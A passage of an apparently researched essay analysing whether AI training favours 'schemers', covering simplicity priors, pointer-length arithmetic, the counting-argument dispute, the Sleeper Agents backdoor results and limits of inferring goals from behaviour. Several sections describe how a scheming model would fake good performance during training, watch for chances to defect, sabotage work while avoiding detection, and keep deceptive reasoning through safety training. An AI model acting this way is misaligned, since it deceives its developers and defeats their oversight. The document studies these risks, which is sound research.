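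A second estimate avoids the question of order. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could serve as goals. Distinct 50-bit strings are enough to tell them apart, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the pointer to the intended goal is about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then choosing a schemer saves at most 50 parameters.

### What fifty bits are worth

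Fifty parameters are one twenty-billionth of a trillion, and Carlsmith concludes that the simplicity advantage of scheming is plausibly very small. But under a prior that falls as 2^(−K), a 50-bit advantage gives odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1. If the slope is 0.1, so that the prior falls as 2^(−0.1K), the odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1.

The two readings of "small" come from different accounts of why training would favour simple goals. Carlsmith finds one account most convincing: a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses and so raises reward. On this account, savings matter as a share of the whole network. If reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in proportion to the free share of parameters, freeing fifty parameters would add 5 × 10^(−11) to it. Even with a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), this would change the odds by a factor of only 1.00000005.

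On the other account, simplicity has an effect before reward does, because random weights compute simple functions more often. Each bit saved then changes the odds by the same factor in a small model as in a large one. In the million-parameter estimate, at one bit per parameter and slope 1, saving a millionth of the network gives odds with about 300,000 digits on this account. Calling the saving negligible therefore assumes the first account, but the measurements of random networks concern the second.

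Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small a change can redirect a pretrained model. They froze a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers. Each number controls a fixed random matrix, which recombines patterns already present in the model's layers. Accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

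Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same number of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on a worked solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit. These results make it plausible that re-aiming a pretrained model takes few bits. But the model was presumably already trying to solve the problems before training, so the results are evidence about its performance rather than its goal.

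Training also supplies many more bits than a pointer contains. In that experiment the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time, so it received at most 90,000 bits of reward. Carlsmith makes a similar point with invented numbers. If goals that lead to scheming outnumbered the rest by 2^100 to 1, and each step of gradient descent at least halved the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would cancel the advantage, and a very large training run might take a million steps.

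This works only if the goals earn different rewards. Ninety thousand bits could easily single out one goal among 2^50 that earn different rewards, but they can't distinguish two goals that always earn the same reward. Hubinger assumes perfect performance, so the goals he compares all earn the same reward.

### From single goals to whole classes

To compare classes, we have to add up the probabilities of their members. Suppose every pointer is a string of bits and no pointer is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where one ends. Coin flips then produce a particular 50-bit pointer with probability 2^(−50). A class's share of the code space is the probability that coin flips produce one of its pointers, and at slope 1 this share is the sum the formula requires.

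As an illustration, let goals that motivate scheming fill 1% of the code space, and let the intended goal have a 50-bit pointer. With equal fit, the odds of scheming are

0.01 ÷ 2^(−50) ≈ 10^13 to 1

Now suppose training makes the intended goal so salient that its pointer costs only 5 bits:

0.01 ÷ 2^(−5) ≈ 0.32

The odds are now about 3 to 1 against scheming. They differ from the previous result only because the length of one pointer changed, and nobody knows how to measure that length. The 1% and both pointer lengths are made up, so neither result is an estimate.

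The slope matters too, though its effect on a class can be the opposite of its effect on a single goal. In the table, all pointers are 50 bits long except where stated. (Giving one goal a 5-bit pointer would lengthen the others by less than a tenth of a bit, which the figures ignore.)

| Slope a | One schemer goal with a free pointer, against a 50-bit intended goal | All schemer goals, against a 50-bit intended goal | All schemer goals, against a 5-bit intended goal |
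|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 × 10^16 to 1 | 10^13 to 1 | 1 to 71 |
| 1.0 | 10^15 to 1 | 10^13 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.9 | 4 × 10^13 to 1 | 10^13 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10^7 to 1 | 10^13 to 1 | 2 million to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 to 1 | 10^13 to 1 | 5 × 10^11 to 1 |

A shallow slope greatly reduces the advantage of one very simple goal but doesn't reduce the number of schemer goals. When all the pointers are equally long, the slope cancels and the odds are a ratio of counts, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether counting goals is legitimate. In the last column, a shallow slope favours scheming, because the 45 bits that salience saves have less effect on the odds. The odds of 32 to 1 at a slope of 0.1 are therefore reassuring only if very few goals lead to scheming.

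With the 5-bit pointer, lowering the slope from 1.0 to 0.9 changes which class is more likely. Even for small Boolean functions, where the slope seems to be near 1, the measurements cannot distinguish between these two values.

### Goals with no connection to training

The method can also be used to predict which goals schemers would have. Carlsmith considers a case where SGD selects very strongly for simple goals, schemers have an advantage because their goals can be simpler, and the path of training makes no difference. The most likely schemer would then have close to the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever it was trained on. If that goal were "maximise hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins could end up with it.

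Carlsmith doubts this, partly because he isn't convinced that the path training takes can be ignored. Most stories about schemers involve goals with some link to training, such as getting gold for all time. Natural selection also gave humans goals that relate understandably to survival and reproduction, though Carlsmith notes that evolution is probably heavily path-dependent.

In the numbered database, the pointer to the nth goal takes about log₂ n bits, so the goal's probability is proportional to 1/n^a, where a is the slope. With 2^50 goals, the simplest has about 3% of the probability at a slope of 1 and 61% at a slope of 2. A confident prediction of hydrogen therefore requires strong selection, with a slope well above 1.

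The broader prediction, that goals have no connection to training, does not require a steep slope. If pointer lengths don't depend on training, then at any slope most of the probability goes to concepts that training never involved, because there are so many of them. Evidence that models learn goals related to their training would therefore count against assigning pointer lengths this way.

The existing evidence is suggestive. The CoinRun and maze agents learned goals linked to their training, but those experiments tested for few other goals, and the agents started from random weights. Claude Opus 4's plan to make paperclips had no apparent link to its later training, but the goal's familiarity from human text seems a better explanation for the plan than a short description does.

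The obvious fix is to give shorter pointers to whatever is salient in training. Carlsmith observes that the intended goal and reward must then get shorter pointers too, since both are especially salient. Long-term variants of the intended goal can also get them. If three such variants got 5-bit pointers in the earlier example, the schemer class would hold about 10% of the code space instead of 1%, and the odds would go from 3 to 1 against scheming to about 3 to 1 for it.

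Strong selection for simplicity would also give a model less reason to scheme. If SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, good performance will not protect a goal unless it is already the simplest. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the model might still aim for a good score, reasoning that it could turn out to be the one the inductive biases favour. Carlsmith is unconvinced, because a model that can tell its goal is too complex would know that the biases do not favour it.

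### What scheming costs

A schemer must work out that performing well serves its long-term goal. It must also keep checking whether to stop cooperating, while its developers may be setting traps. If it sabotages work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith expects working out the value of good performance to be fairly easy and the checking to be harder, at least for models only somewhat better than humans.

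For a rough estimate, Carlsmith imagines a network that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to cooperate with training takes 10 of them, scheming uses 0.1% of the available computation. Even if a simpler goal saves a million parameters, that is only 0.0001% of the network. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra computation outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

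The two percentages refer to different resources, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember the conclusion from earlier. Remembering it would save running time but take up storage, which adds complexity.

In the formula, extra running time affects the odds through fit if it lowers reward. Suppose the complexity prior gave the right starting odds for reinforcement learning with a penalty, which nobody has shown. Cancelling odds of 10^13 to 1 would then take a reward gap of about 30 × β, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.3 when β = 0.01 and 0.03 when β = 0.001. If losing 0.1% of the computation lowered reward by 0.001, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.1 when β = 0.01 or 2.7 when β = 0.001, so the checking and the concealment would have to lower reward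 by much more to cancel them.

Training might also favour algorithms simply because they are fast, but Hubinger doubts that developers could make much use of this. In one experiment on machine translation, the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new examples. Hubinger infers that favouring simplicity works better on real-world data than favouring speed, and expects developers to keep building larger models that can run slow, simple algorithms. According to Carlsmith, Rohin Shah has replied that current models do not fit their training data completely, which makes it less clear that the experiment applies to them.

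Extra machinery could carry a much larger penalty, because it adds to K. *The behavioral selection model* notes that discussions of simplicity usually consider only the goal, not all the weights involved in pursuing it. A schemer may need a rule for when to stop seeking reward, which Redwood Research describes as possible additional circuitry that training never uses. At slope 1, just over 43 bits of such machinery would cancel odds of 10^13 to 1, and 43 bits is less than three 16-bit parameters, or between five and six typed characters. Hubinger's decomposition is reliable only if the two models' optimisation procedures match to within a few bits.

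Kirk's objection has an even larger effect. If a schemer must store a 50-bit pointer to the training objective in addition to the pointer to its own goal, the probability of the whole schemer class falls by a factor of 2^50:

(0.01 × 2^(−50)) ÷ 2^(−50) = 0.01

The odds are now 100 to 1 against scheming. They are the same if every model already has the pointer and the intended goal can use it without adding complexity. A schemer could avoid the storage by working out the training objective each time, but this would take more reasoning. Whether the odds favor scheming therefore depends on whether a trained network stores the link between its goal and good performance or recomputes it.

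Someone who is uncertain about such questions can believe in a gap of many bits and still give a moderate probability. In a comment on the talk, Hubinger put the chance that scaling up language modelling would eventually produce a schemer at about 70%. If 70% of training runs produced a schemer, the gap would be just over one bit. But Hubinger also said there that a gap of only one or two bits, in either direction, would be surprising for almost any kind of training. The 70% mostly reflects Hubinger's uncertainty about which side has the large advantage.

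The same is true of the invented examples. At slope 1, equal credence in the 50-bit and 5-bit pointers for the intended goal gives a probability of scheming of about 62%. Replacing odds of 10^13 to 1 with 10^6 to 1 in the 50-bit case would barely change that figure, but lowering the credence in that case from 50% to 10% would reduce it to about 32%.

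## The dispute over counting possible goals

When every goal takes the same number of bits to specify, the odds between two classes of goals depend only on how many goals each class contains. Researchers disagree about whether such a count is evidence of what training will produce. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, since counting goals, functions, programs or weight settings gives very different results.

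### Carlsmith's two arguments

Carlsmith describes a "strict" counting argument and a "hazy" one. The strict argument covers only models that earn high reward. In the gold-coin example, an intended-goal model has to value coins and a reward-seeker has to value reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. So among the possible models that do well in training, more are schemers than non-schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

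Carlsmith does not endorse this argument, because it seems to assume that SGD is equally likely to select each individual model. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. If we don't know what Bob likes, we might start closer to equal odds for each cuisine than for each restaurant. SGD might likewise favour one class of models as a whole.

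Carlsmith gives the most weight to the hazy argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids schemers. The number of goals makes scheming a serious hypothesis but does not set its probability. By comparison, Carlsmith would not by default give significant weight to the possibility that a model seeks reward because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that depends on one peculiar goal. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and worries that scheming may seem plausible partly because people in the field take it so seriously.

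### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* responds with a parallel argument. To generalise, a network must compute a fairly specific function. An overfitting network matches the training examples but can fail on new ones in almost any way. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so SGD should be expected to select one that overfits. Many researchers did expect this of models with more parameters than training examples, but in practice large networks usually generalise.

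Belrose and Pope illustrate the argument with a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 10^8 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from problems to answers is

19,999^(10^8) ≈ 10^430,100,828

About 10^430,096,561 of the possible functions fit a training set of 992 problems. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions with more than 50% test accuracy is too small for standard software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is about one in 10^185,000,000. If SGD were equally likely to pick any function that fits the training set, a network would almost certainly not learn to add.

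The example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which reports results for transformers trained on this task with training sets of different sizes. Performance improved slowly with more data up to about 415 problems and much faster after that. An even distribution over functions cannot explain any such improvement, because it treats the answers to different problems as independent, so seeing some answers gives no information about the rest.

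Belrose and Pope reject the explanation that networks cannot compute the functions that generalise badly, citing poisoned networks like the one in the local-volume experiments. In one experiment, SGD reached a test accuracy of 98.5%, although nearby weights fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%.

### The principle of indifference

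Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for coins and dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that people design these to have equally likely outcomes. If we applied the principle to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to often stop balanced on a corner.

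The answers the principle of indifference gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If the options are "the model schemes" and "the model does not scheme", each gets a probability of 1/2. If they are schemer, reward-seeker and intended-goal model, scheming gets 1/3. If each possible goal is a separate option, scheming is almost certain. The principle gives no reason to prefer one division to another.

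Belrose and Pope apply the same criticism to the hazy argument, because there also seem to be many ways to overfit. Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about deep learning would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. We learn something about what SGD favours from the fact that networks generalise, but not necessarily whether it favours schemers. Similarly, if Bob goes golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he likes golf but still know little about which restaurant he would choose.

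Carlsmith argues that applying the lesson to goals requires naming the property that SGD favours and showing that schemers lack it. If the property is behaving the same way on training and test data, a schemer could be said to have it, because it pursues the same goal in both. If the property is simplicity, schemers might have more of it than other models.

This reply seems right but limited. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers, but justifying a probability of 0.1% or less also requires evidence about inductive biases.

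### Functions, programs and weights

Evan Hubinger objected that the overfitting argument relies on a count of functions when it should use a count of programs. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while a vast number fit the points and do something else elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, because anyone can pad the shortest one with comments or other bits that have no effect, and a count of programs has to include them all.

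The addition example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every program is 20,000 bits long, and a program that adds needs 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 bits can take any values. A program that memorises the training answers needs about 14.3 bits for each one, or roughly 14,200 bits for all 992. That leaves at most 5,800 free bits, even if those bits determine its answers to every other problem. Programs that add therefore outnumber all the memorising programs by at least

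2^(19,000 − 5,800) = 2^13,200 to 1

which is a number with almost 4,000 digits. The length of 1,000 bits is a guess, but the conclusion would survive a much larger one. This count also predicts that generalising takes enough data. With fewer than about 70 training problems, memorising would need fewer bits than adding, and the memorisers would win.

Belrose replied that neural networks are not programs of this kind, because training adjusts a network's weights but leaves its structure and size fixed. Hubinger agreed that program length is a poor guide to networks in some respects, and had used it because it is easy to reason about. Hubinger held that any formal model should at least predict generalisation, which a count of functions does not do. Hubinger was also happy to count settings of the weights, but said, "I don't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively".

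There is good evidence that counting weight settings would predict generalisation. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that a random network that fits the data typically generalises well if a narrow network could have produced the labels. Simple functions need fewer of the weights and leave the rest free to vary, so a uniform distribution over weights strongly favours simple functions. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the size of the narrow network, not that of the larger random network.

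The three-weight network with eight-row tables shows the same effect on a small scale. After training on four rows, the probability of the all-zero table depends on the thing counted:

| What is counted | Probability of the all-zero table |
|---|---|
| All tables that fit the data | 1/16 |
| Tables that fit and that the network can compute | 1/6 |
| Random weight settings that fit | 1/2 |

### What the two sides still disagree about

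Both sides therefore reject counts of functions. They also agree that the volume of weight space that leads to each kind of model would be relevant, and that nobody can yet calculate it for schemers. Hubinger liked the idea of using Gaussian processes, the approximation behind the early measurements of P(f), but said it would be hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a property like deception.

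Some of the remaining disagreement is about words, as Belrose acknowledged it might be. Belrose would not call the correct calculation a counting argument, because it weights each setting of the network's parameters by its probability under the distribution from which developers draw the initial parameters. That distribution is a fact about how training begins, so using it requires no principle of indifference.

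The choice of distribution over starting weights can still matter. Tanh networks with large random weights mostly compute complex functions, so sampling weights evenly from a very wide range could give a quite different prior from the small starting weights that developers normally use. A count that treats equal volumes of weight space as equally likely is correct only if the starting distribution does the same, or if the difference has little effect, as in ReLU networks.

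A more important disagreement is about what Hubinger's original argument showed. In the talk that compared Christs, Luthers and Pascals, Hubinger said there was essentially only one Christ. Critics pointed out that this cannot be a count of weight settings, because rearranging a network's units gives many settings that compute the same function. Hubinger answered that the talk was simplified. Belrose's main objection still stands: the claim that more weight settings produce schemers than intended-goal models is empirical and could easily be false.

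One critic of Carlsmith's report argued that its counting argument is false, using an image generator as an example. The generator could draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw the picture the user asked for. There are many possible llamas but only one way to skip this step. Yet drawing any llama requires particular weights in the early layers, which could otherwise take almost any values. Networks with hidden llamas are therefore rarer than networks without them. Choosing a long-term goal and working out that it requires good performance might restrict the weights in the same way.

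Hubinger replied that a capable model needs some way to work out how to do well in training, and reasoning from a long-term goal might be the easiest. A reward-seeker would instead have to store a description of what gets rewarded in training. The llama contributes nothing to the final picture, so the analogy holds only if a schemer's reasoning is similarly unnecessary. Nobody has measured how many weights either kind of reasoning would restrict.

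### Are counting and simplicity the same argument?

Carlsmith notes that the strict counting argument sometimes appears among arguments about simplicity. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same. A list of every possible goal is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program contains only the shorter string, its goal is whatever random bits come next in memory. A shorter description leaves more bits free, so it covers more complete programs.

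A reviewer of the essay asked why the number of possible goals matters if simplicity determines how much weight each goal gets. In a lottery, the number of losing tickets matters because every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, an estimate of 0.6 for its probability of heads is very likely to be close, even though almost all possible values are wrong. Another participant answered that counting still works if the number of possibilities is multiplied by their relative probability.

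That answer can be written as

probability of a class = number of members × average probability of a member

As Byrnes says, the two descriptions give the same total if every bit of the program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the reviewer correctly points out that the number of goals is only one factor in the product, since it is multiplied by their average probability. In the measurements of random networks, these factors roughly cancelled, so complex functions had about the same total probability as simple ones despite being far more numerous. Carlsmith also grants that the set of possible goals seems infinite and needs a measure rather than a literal count.

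The overfitting case is consistent with Byrnes's version, since counting programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that an overfitting network should be simpler than one that generalises, because it could compute something very simple, such as a constant, outside the training set. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function does not seem simple.

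A calculation supports Carlsmith here. A program that adds correctly on the training problems and outputs zero everywhere else has to recognise the training problems. Singling out 992 random problems among 100 million takes about 18,000 bits, far more than an addition program is likely to need. A schemer doesn't need such a list, since a single sign that training is over, such as access to real money, might be enough.

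A rule with a rare exception is a closer analogy for scheming than memorisation is. A program that adds correctly unless the first number is 9,999 needs only a few dozen more bits than plain addition, and 992 random training problems have about a 91% chance of not exposing it. It would get 99.99% of all problems right, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish it from perfect addition. Good generalisation is therefore evidence against memorising but very weak evidence against rare exceptions. The program prior still favours plain addition over any single program with such an exception, and the total prior probability of all such programs depends on how many bits it takes to include an exception.

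Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues as evidence that performance carries over even to test data that look fairly different. One reader pointed out that the relevant plot seems to compare performance on two test sets rather than on training and test data. Either way, a schemer would behave well on any test that it did not recognise as a real opportunity.

The reviewer also cited the CoinRun agents trained with the coin in random places in a few levels. They could have learned any of a vast number of strange goals that fit those levels, but they mostly learned to go for coins. Byrnes answered that these agents could not scheme. For a model that can scheme, almost any long-term goal is compatible with every training example, because the model gives the right answers to pursue its goal later. Byrnes agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons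 to rule out scheming.

### Do measured biases count against schemers?

Belrose and Pope briefly give two reasons to think that the inductive biases of neural networks disfavour scheming. The first is that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving.

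Measurements show that random and trained transformers are biased toward functions with low sensitivity. But those experiments flipped single bits in short strings, whereas a small change to a text can greatly change its meaning. For example, any useful language model responds very differently to "delete the file" and "don't delete the file". Once a network has learned an internal feature that represents such a difference, its later layers can respond smoothly to that feature. The low-frequency argument would be stronger if researchers had measured this bias relative to the features of a pretrained model, including any that represent whether the model is in training.

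The second reason is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. Many designs let signals skip layers, so the output combines many paths of different lengths. Scheming seems to need a chain of reasoning, which is harder to fit into a shallow path.

Counting arrangements shows how a bias towards short paths could arise. Suppose each reasoning step occupies one layer and the signal can skip the other layers. A chain of eight steps fits into ten layers in 45 ways. Two independent chains of four steps, also eight steps in total, fit in 210² = 44,100 ways. The shorter chains have an advantage of almost 1,000 to 1, or about ten bits. These numbers describe a toy network, but an advantage of this size could matter for the relative odds of different goals.

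A model can get around the depth limit by recalling a conclusion it has already learned or by writing out its reasoning, although developers can then read that reasoning.

Byrnes replied more generally that a bias against planning cannot favour one capable model over another if training has overcome it in both. Random networks cannot plan or deceive effectively, so their prior is certainly biased against such abilities, but the question about scheming concerns models that already have them.

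Suppose the abilities to plan and to understand people require 200 bits, and a schemer needs 10 more to use them for a hidden goal. The schemer is then at a 210-bit disadvantage to a random network with neither ability, but only a 10-bit disadvantage to an equally capable model with the intended goal, before counting any difference in the complexity of their goals. Byrnes's reply removes the shared 200 bits but not the extra 10, so low-frequency and shallow-network biases could still make schemers less likely if they affect how a model uses its abilities.

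Hubinger cited the Sleeper Agents experiments as evidence on this question. He and his colleagues trained language models to hide an unwanted behaviour and to reason deceptively about it, then gave them ordinary safety training. The training removed the deception from small models but not from large ones. Critics objected that the researchers had installed the behaviour deliberately, and that deception arising from a model's own goal might respond differently to safety training. The result is evidence that inductive biases do not reliably remove deceptive reasoning once a large model has it, but it is much weaker evidence about how often such reasoning would arise.

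### The argument in 2026

An essay published in May 2026 restated the case against counting with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then choose a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that it is longer than the triangle's sides depends on the method:

- If we choose two random points on the circle and join them, it is 1/3.
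- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, it is 1/2.
- If we choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, it is 1/4.

All three methods of choosing a chord seem natural, and all spread probability evenly over something. The essay concludes that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method. If complicated AI systems are described only by their goals, the proportions of different goals may reflect that description more than the systems themselves, just as some flat maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

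One commenter replied that almost any way of distributing probability over goals would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless someone deliberately built in a lot of specific information. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness. The commenter then proposed counting all the weight settings of one enormous transformer, which is at least well defined, and argued that some would produce a superintelligent system but very few of those systems would be friendly.

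The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point but compared it to counting DNA sequences. Perhaps very few of the sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet natural selection produces legs quite readily. We can therefore infer little from an outcome's small share of the possibilities until we know how strongly the selection process favours that outcome.

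By the end of the exchange, the two were closer than their opening positions suggested. The author agreed that counts should provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train models. The commenter gave invented odds of 1 to 10^9999 that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, but put the chance at perhaps 50% after pretraining and further training. On those figures, whether a network is friendly depends almost entirely on how training changes the odds.

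## Why a prior over functions is not a prior over motivations

Counting every weight setting of a large transformer would give the probability P(f) of each function f it can compute. Getting odds between goals would still require sorting those functions by goal, which is the fourth of the five steps from random weights to odds. This sorting is difficult for several reasons, most of which would remain even if researchers could measure P(f) perfectly.

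### Functions on a short list of inputs

A function gives an output for every possible input, but Mingard and colleagues identified each function only by the labels it gave to a small test set. They describe this as a coarse-graining of the function on all possible images. Without this coarse-graining, they could not have estimated probabilities by sampling.

The three-weight network shows what a coarse-grained function leaves out. Suppose an experimenter records only the four rows in which the first input is 0. The record is 0000 whenever the second and third weights are both negative, which has probability 1/4. Six complete tables share this record, and the 1/4 is the sum of their probabilities. The record therefore looks like one very common function, but the total doesn't show how probable each table is.

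A longer list of inputs helps only if the goals lead to different actions on some of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so any list omits almost all of them. Two models could agree on a million listed prompts and differ on one that gives them control of a company's payments. Researchers can't add that prompt to the list until they think of it.

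### One behaviour, many goals

Even a complete table would not determine a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confident play has convinced her that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are opposites here, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same action.

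The same goal can also lead to different actions. A reward-seeker that believes the automated tests are thorough will fix the bug. If it believes they check only three cases, it may write code that handles just those three. If it can't find out what the tests check, it may fix the bug. Adding up P(f) over "the functions of reward-seekers" therefore requires assumptions about what reward-seekers believe and can do.

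Economists and computer scientists have studied for decades how to infer preferences from choices, a problem known in machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent by its rewards, its beliefs about where each action leads, and how much it discounts the future. If the agent faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, its behaviour consists of 20 independent probabilities. By their method of counting, the rewards, beliefs and discount rate come to 321 numbers, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

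The rewards remain ambiguous even if an observer knows the agent's beliefs and discount rate. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward for taking action a in situation s to

new reward(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average h of the next situation) − h(s)

γ is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so they don't change the agent's choices.

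For example, an agent can press a left button, which opens a red room, or a right button, which opens a blue room. It then leaves through the room it opened. If γ = 1 and h is 5 for the red room and 0 elsewhere, the formula turns the first set of rewards into the second.

| Action | Original rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Press the left button | 0 | 5 |
| Leave through the red room | 1 | −4 |
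| Press the right button | 0 | 0 |
| Leave through the blue room | 0 | 0 |

Going left earns a total of 1 under either set, and going right earns 0, so agents with either set always press the left button, and observing them with this wiring can't tell them apart. If we swap the wiring and tell both agents, the one with the original rewards presses the right button, because it wants to leave through the red room. The other still presses the left button, which now earns it 5, while the right button would earn it −4.

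Observing an agent in more than one environment can therefore help. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different rules determine an agent's rewards up to a constant. Moving maze agents to new mazes relies on the same idea. But such results assume that the agent chooses in a known way. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents whose discount rate changes with the length of the delay, as people's seems to. They found that these agents' behaviour generally reveals too little about their rewards to determine which policy would be best for them. Knowing what an agent likes best also isn't enough to determine how it ranks everything else. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves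 that two reward functions can agree on the best actions in every situation and still rank other policies differently, unless there is only one situation and two possible actions.

### Preferences and mistakes

People make mistakes, and so do AI models. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer about an agent without assuming that it is rational. They split its behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, however badly:

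p(R) = π

Here π is what the agent does in every possible situation, and the observer is assumed to know all of it already, so further tests would reveal nothing new. The first, almost trivial result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is Occam's razor, in the form of a prior that favours short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't work here, because three absurd explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be:

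- The planner produces π whatever the reward, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* applies these explanations to people, which means that we have no preferences, are always fully rational, or are always fully anti-rational.

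The proof starts from the shortest explanation of any kind. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into each of the three absurd explanations. Each is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest explanation. Similarly, a little extra code turns any explanation into its opposite. If a woman loves tea and usually acts accordingly, her behaviour also fits the theory that she hates tea and usually acts against her own wishes, which is about as short as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann find that penalising long running times as well as long programs does not solve the problem.

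Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that any explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, which observation alone cannot supply.

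Critics have mostly attacked this second part. They argue that the brain produces behaviour by way of real preferences and real biases, so the shortest program that produces human behaviour might do the same. The absurd explanations would then contain the sensible one and be slightly longer. The sensible explanation can be complicated because the behaviour is complicated too. The critics add that the same reasoning would rule out physics. A universe that starts empty, with a law listing everything that will ever happen, also fits all the evidence, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor cannot help to find the laws of nature. A defender of the theorem answered that physicists want to predict events, and with unlimited data they could. Someone with a complete record of a person's behaviour could also predict it perfectly, but would still have to decide which actions were mistakes.

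The critics are right that nobody has shown the sensible explanation to be longer. Their reply also shows a problem with treating small constants as negligible, because at slope 1, ten extra bits make an explanation about 1,000 times less probable. Even a short wrapper could therefore rule out the absurd explanations, but its length depends on the programming language. Which of two opposite explanations is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list or the smallest.

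Another reply is to restrict what counts as a goal. On one proposal, behaviour is directed at a goal only if it is much harder to compute than the goal and the beliefs that explain it. "Win at chess" meets this test because the rules take a page and playing well takes an enormous search, but "do whatever π does" is as complex as π and so fails. Its proposer conjectured that sufficiently intelligent behaviour would determine its goal quite closely, but later thought the formal statement was probably false and hoped to find a version that worked. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that takes a particular goal, or a set of candidate goals, as an input. Both approaches make progress by adding an assumption about which goals to consider.

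Developers can also look inside their models. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who read the code could tell what she wanted, provided the variables meant what their names suggest. A neural network's weights have no names, so researchers must first work out what its internal signals represent.

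In practice, people who sort functions by goal assume that the model is good at pursuing whatever goal it has. This assumption is reasonable for a capable model on familiar tasks, but in unfamiliar situations, a model that pursues the intended goal badly can behave the same way as a model that pursues a different goal well.

### Simple goals and complicated tables

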